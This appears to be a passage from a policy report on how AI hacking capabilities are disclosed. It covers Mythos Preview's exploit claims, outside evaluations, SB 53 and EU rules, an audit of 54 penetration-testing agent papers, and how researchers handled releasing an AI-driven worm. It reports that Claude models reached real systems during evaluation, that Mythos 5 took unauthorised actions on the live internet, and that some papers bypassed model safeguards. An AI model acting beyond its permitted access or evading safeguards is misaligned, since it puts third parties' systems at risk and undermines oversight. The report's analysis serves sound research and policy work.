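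The ledger now lists the FreeBSD flaw, and known patches have risen to 629, which answers much of this criticism. Two of Garrity's other objections are still partly valid. The ledger gives severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so nobody can check how an assessor reached a rating. Some patches also appeared before Anthropic had reported the bug. In those cases, the maintainers or another researcher may have found the bug first, and Anthropic's report did not make the software more secure. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the bugs it had reported were duplicates of one another.

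Claude's severity ratings are less reliable for critical bugs than the overall agreement rate suggests. In April, outside reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Anthropic reasoned that if this rate held, its remaining findings would include more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities. By November the sample had grown to 1,868 findings, and exact agreement was still 88 per cent. But Claude had rated 302 of these findings critical, and the outside firms agreed on only 170, or 56 per cent. They moved another 110 down to high severity, so most of the disputed bugs are still serious. The firms also rated 19 bugs critical that Claude had rated lower, bringing their total to 189. By their standards, Claude's total was about 60 per cent too high. Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because they know more about how each project judges severity.

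The most disputed count is Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits for Firefox. The number counts successful attempts, and several may use the same flaw. Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities, and Mozilla had already patched them in the next version of Firefox. The exploits ran in a test program that imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox that protects real users. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this limit, but in a footnote. Schneier on Security's essay overstates the result by describing the exploits as 181 usable attacks made from vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in the browser.

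The blog flyingpenguin goes further in *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*, which says the Firefox result falls to 4.4 per cent on page 52 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. An earlier post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complains that only seven of the card's 244 pages support the claim that the model is too dangerous to release, and that those pages contain no catalogue numbers, standard severity scores or baseline for comparison. This complaint is reasonable about the system card but less fair to Anthropic's evidence as a whole, since the technical post from the same day compares the model with Opus 4.6 and names some bugs. The improvement over Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test is real evidence, but 181 is not the number of ways into a browser.

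### What outside evaluators found

Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separated two claims that the announcement had combined. It found strong evidence for a jump in the model's ability to write exploits. The estimate that the model is seven months ahead of trend has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so it is fairly certain that there was a jump, though its size is unclear.

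According to the review, some people saw no jump because they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version partners received in April. Several of the tests were also too easy to show which model was stronger.

The evidence about finding vulnerabilities was weaker. Reports of high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools they had used before. Curl is only one project, and an unusually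 well-checked one, but the result suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what there was to find. Epoch AI thinks discovery has improved mainly through fewer false reports and better judgement of severity.

Epoch AI's review reached its own conclusions, but it relied on many scores that Anthropic, OpenAI and their partners had reported from their own tests. Government institutes such as AISI can run the models themselves. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

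But these networks had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and AISI did not lower a model's score for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as the technology reporter Quinn noted. That is a large gap, because an attack that sets off alarms but succeeds on an undefended test network might fail within minutes at a bank.

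Evaluators also withhold information. AISI published many of its results as charts, so Epoch AI had to read the numbers off them. For the network with three successes, AISI did not publish the average progress that Epoch AI needed, so the result stayed out of the index. CAISI describes its methods in some detail and uses public tests for hacking ability, but it keeps private the 30 malicious requests it uses to test safeguards. It gives no reason, but publishing them would let developers train their models to refuse those particular requests, and the next test would then show little. Outsiders also can't repeat CAISI's measurements of the closed models, because they can't get versions without the outer safeguards.

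Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. Not publishing them protects nobody, because anyone can download the model, and attackers can run the tests themselves. CAISI's report mainly informed defenders and officials who would not have run the tests.

Letting more people check has its own dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Structured access for academics is still a good idea, but the laboratories that receive such models need to be able to contain them.

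### What the rules require

No law requires a developer to give a complete account of a model's hacking ability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to publish exploit counts or costs.

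SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it may well exclude a model that helps a skilled criminal write exploits, which is the danger Anthropic stressed in April.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. For models used only internally, developers send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the public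 may learn nothing about them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers hacking more directly. It lists cyber offence among the risks that companies must assess, and mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a full report to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

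Sending the details to a regulator is a sensible way to inform a government without informing attackers, if the regulator has the staff to test what it receives, but it does little to help a maintainer decide whether to worry.

Companies also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's policy promises a risk report every three to six months, and a published risk discussion whenever the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company broke this policy. The charge is possible only because Anthropic's commitment was specific, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

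## What do academic authors release, and what do conferences require?

AI companies mostly follow policies they wrote themselves, but academic researchers have to satisfy conference reviewers to publish their papers. The main security conferences increasingly want authors to discuss how their work could do harm. Some also want the code, so a researcher who has built a hacking agent may face pressure both to withhold it and to release it.

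### An audit of 54 papers

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers write about the ethics of AI agents that carry out penetration tests. Its 2026 version covers 54 papers published since 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report results and have as its main contribution a working agent in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks. Happe and Cito found 35 qualifying papers among 215 search results from Scopus, a database of academic publications. Because Scopus misses many preprints, they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential ones, and added 19.

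They scored each paper on eleven points. Most of these come from the conferences' 2026 rules and from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Happe did the scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored the papers, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

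| What the audit looked for | Result among the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 had one, and 17 more discussed ethics elsewhere |
| People affected and how they benefit | All named at least one group, and 30 named several |
| Harms and benefits | 24 mentioned both, but only 4 weighed them and stated a decision |
| Possible misuse | 31 recognised it |
| Effect of future models | 9 mentioned it |
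| Protection of the experiment | 49 described some |
| Review by an ethics board | 1 reported an ethical screening, and 9 others might have needed a review |
| Reporting new vulnerabilities | Only 1 found any, and its authors reported them |
| Reporting bypassed model safeguards | 9 bypassed safeguards, and none told the provider |
| Release conditions | 21 released code, 6 only prompts, 4 withheld or gated code, 23 did not say |
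| Advice to defenders | 13 gave general advice, and 4 gave advice specific to AI attackers |

The main finding is that researchers recognise in 57 per cent of the papers that their agent could help attackers as well as defenders (dual use), but report a concrete measure against misuse in only 15 per cent. Nearly all describe precautions such as running the agent in a sandbox. These protect the experiment and anyone it might reach by accident, but a stranger who downloads the agent can remove them.

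Half of the papers release source code or offensive prompts, and 43 per cent do not say whether the code is available. Only 7 per cent explicitly withhold it or restrict access to it for security reasons. Seven per cent give defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as how to build traps that waste an agent's time.

Of the eight teams that took a concrete measure, four withheld or gated their code and took no other such measure. The other four released code or prompts and told defenders how to respond. Overall, teams that released code or prompts were more likely to recognise dual use (70 per cent, against 44 per cent of the rest), so overlooking the danger does not seem to be why they published.

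More worryingly, only two papers mention that better models will make the agent more useful to attackers, although anyone can use a new model with an old scaffold.

The audit measures what researchers report and cannot show whether anybody misused their agents. Authors who don't mention code may still have put it on GitHub, or may have withheld it for safety without saying so. On the most generous assumptions, including that every silent author withheld code deliberately, 38 papers took some measure and 52 recognised a risk. This makes the gap much smaller, but it credits researchers with decisions they may never have made. Happe is an author of five of the 54 papers, which gives him a stake in the scoring, although the audit also criticises his early work for bypassing safeguards without telling the provider.

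Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, as well as systems that only generate exploits, and only one of the 54 papers they studied reported new vulnerabilities. The agents in those papers are more like ARTEX than like a scaffold that searches source code for zero-days. Their figures are good evidence of how academics publish penetration-testing agents, but weaker evidence of how academics publish methods for finding new bugs.

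### Conference rules

Conferences tightened their ethics rules after several controversies. In one, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. They found that the rules differ between conferences and change from year to year. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in 2025, which surprised many authors. It rejected over 20 per cent of the papers in its first round under the new rules, mainly because the section was missing.

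Happe and Cito compared six conferences and found that their 2026 rules still varied a good deal. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference requires something only in certain cases or merely encourages it.

| Conference | Ethics section | Weighing harms and benefits | Measures against harm | Discussion of dual use | Reporting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
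| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. None of the six requires every author to discuss dual use.

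The most detailed rules are in USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026). Authors had to identify everyone their work might affect, describe the harms they had and hadn't prevented, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. The guidelines list faster ways of finding vulnerabilities as an example of work that can help attackers as well as defenders, and warn that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. They could also reject a paper if its authors had found vulnerabilities but, without a convincing reason, had not yet told the people responsible for the software. CCS refers its authors to the same guidelines.

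Separate USENIX rules on openness required authors to provide their code and data when they submitted a paper, or explain why they couldn't. USENIX accepts that authors may need to keep an attack method from being misused before defences are in place, and elsewhere gives zero-day exploits as an example of material they may have ethical reasons to withhold. They should still make the rest public. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, reviewers judge the reasons for withholding, and authors who fail to persuade them must provide the material or lose their place. The conference can also withdraw an acceptance if the promised code is not available.

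USENIX Security 2026 required researchers to justify either publishing a dangerous agent or keeping it private. This seems fair, since either decision can do harm and the most common choice in the audit was to say nothing. For the 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, though it still requires the appendix on code and data. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information, but an author who releases everything can now submit without discussing misuse, while one who withholds code must explain why.

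A compulsory ethics section may not change what authors do. Most papers in the audit would have failed the 2026 rules, but many could have passed after a few hours of writing. Happe and Cito therefore doubt that the rules will close the gap they found, and want conferences to ask specifically about release conditions and help for defenders. Several researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed also worried about box-ticking, such as authors having a language model write the ethics section.

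### What researchers held back

Researchers faced this choice well before most of these rules existed. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported in one paper that AI agents could exploit known vulnerabilities, and in another that teams of agents could exploit zero-days, but they withheld their prompts. Happe and Cito count both among the four papers whose authors withheld code or restricted access to it for security reasons. They note that Fang and colleagues also contacted the model's provider about the dangerous abilities they had seen.

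Critics complain that nobody else can check the results when the prompts are withheld, because readers can't tell how much the agents worked out and how much was in their instructions. The problem gets worse once developers retire the models used, since even someone who obtains the prompts then can't repeat the experiment. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. Attackers who want a hacking agent can now choose from the 21 in the audit whose code is public, so they hardly need one from 2024.

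Three decisions from 2026 show how differently researchers now handle the same problem.

The *MobileCybench* team decided what to release mainly by whether bugs were already public. While building and running their benchmark, the researchers found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities in popular Android apps. Maintainers had confirmed 12 of these and patched seven. The team released the test environments and 495 probes (automatic checks that detect whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules), but withheld the agents' exploits and run logs. It released matching vulnerable and patched versions of the apps for only five of the bugs, and promised to add the others as fixes come out.

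This helps future research, since anyone can run a new agent on the same apps and compare its score. The published scores are harder to check. For example, the researchers edited five probes after agents had triggered them, and outsiders can't replay the original exploits to confirm that the edits made no difference.

The decision is a less complete safety measure than it looks. The paper lists how many vulnerabilities the agents found in each app, which shows an attacker where to search, and an attacker's own agent could use the probes to check whether it has succeeded. Someone with a capable model could probably rediscover some of the unpatched bugs this way. But the apps are open source and widely used, so attackers may already be searching them.

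The MobileCybench researchers say they considered the dual-use question, as the teams behind two earlier benchmarks had, and followed those teams in choosing to release their work. That precedent would not be enough for USENIX, which tells authors not to assume that the ethical analysis of similar work applies to their own. Models had improved a great deal since the earlier benchmarks appeared, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis.

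Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) withheld much more in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Theirs runs an open-weight model on machines it has taken over and uses that model to work out an attack on each new target. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm broke into an average of 23 and copied itself to 20.

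Before publishing, the researchers sought guidance from their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They left parts of the agent's design out of the paper, including the tools it can use. Only the team has access to the code, settings and experimental data, but the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply for access. The team plans to release the test environment to everyone. The researchers did not give the worm ways to hide, because they could show that the threat was real without doing so.

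This caution is easy to defend, because a worm can spread far beyond whoever first ran it and no AI company can cut this one off from its model. But it is also a serious loss to science. Guan and colleagues withheld the scaffold, so other researchers can't yet test one of the paper's most interesting claims, that a good scaffold can largely make up for the limited knowledge of a small model running on a single graphics processor. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack. The team's consultations helped it decide how to contain the worm, who should have access and what to publish, but they are no substitute for having someone repeat the experiment.

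The case for secrecy is weakest for *Baselines Before Architecture*, which compared plain coding agents with specialised systems on the XBOW web applications. Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs released their code, prompts, agent settings and a table of all 1,456 attempts. They published two of the logs, with the flags removed, and withheld the rest to avoid spreading "unnecessary exploit payload collections".

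XBOW's applications are public and deliberately vulnerable, so publishing the missing logs wouldn't expose a bug in a real website. A large collection of successful attacks might help someone train an open-weight model to hack. That would be a better reason to withhold the logs, but the researchers don't mention it. Dhakal and colleagues concede that their released data can't show every internet address the agents tried to contact, and full logs might help settle whether an agent ever looked up a published solution. In their own checklist, the researchers also ask future authors for enough logs to analyse why agents fail, and two logs from 1,456 attempts are far too few for that.

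### Could trusted reviewers check the rest?

To check a result, other researchers need to know what the agent was given, what it did and how its makers scored it. Attackers mostly want a working agent or exploit. When these are different materials, as they largely are for MobileCybench, researchers can publish what others need to check the result and hold back what attackers want. For the worm, researchers and attackers need the same material, because the scaffold is both the subject of the research and the weapon. If the team withholds the scaffold, nobody outside the team can check the result unless trusted people can examine the scaffold privately.

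Conferences already have reviewers who can examine sensitive material, and the new USENIX rules make better use of them. In 2026, if authors gave reviewers any code, their paper could be accepted only if that code stayed public. An author with a dangerous agent therefore had good reason to show reviewers none of its code. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit sensitive material where possible and mark what they won't publish. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper can see this material, and they must keep it confidential.

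This is an improvement, but reviewers can read code without reproducing the result. USENIX checks whether code works only after accepting a paper, and only if the authors opt in. Testing a worm would also require an isolated network and several weeks, which is a lot to ask of volunteer reviewers. A conference could instead appoint a small team to run the few agents that are too dangerous to publish, and print a short statement of what the team reproduced. Authors could publish a hash commitment to their logs at the same time.

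University ethics boards are less suited to the job. USENIX warns that these boards are not expected to understand security research well, and neither USENIX nor CCS treats their approval as enough. Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from the life sciences, where institutions already review research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before developers published a new hacking system, specialist boards would judge how far it might spread. But the researchers point out that a language model is cheap compared with a biological laboratory. A board could therefore keep one system private without doing much to stop an outsider from building a similar one.

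Guan and colleagues plan to give vetted researchers access to their agent. Independent researchers could then run it and publish what they find, which is more convincing than a reviewer's private approval. This plan has the usual drawbacks of a gated release. It would also be more credible if someone other than the original team chose who gets access, since researchers have an interest in keeping out their harshest critics.

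These checks work only if authors wait for them before releasing their code. USENIX lets researchers post preprints during review, and conference rules don't bind people who never submit a paper. In the audit, 68 per cent of the papers found only as preprints came with public code or prompts, compared with 40 per cent of those in the Scopus group, but the samples are too small to be sure that the difference is real. If a preprint links to the agent's code, a reviewer who objects months later can't undo the release by rejecting the paper.
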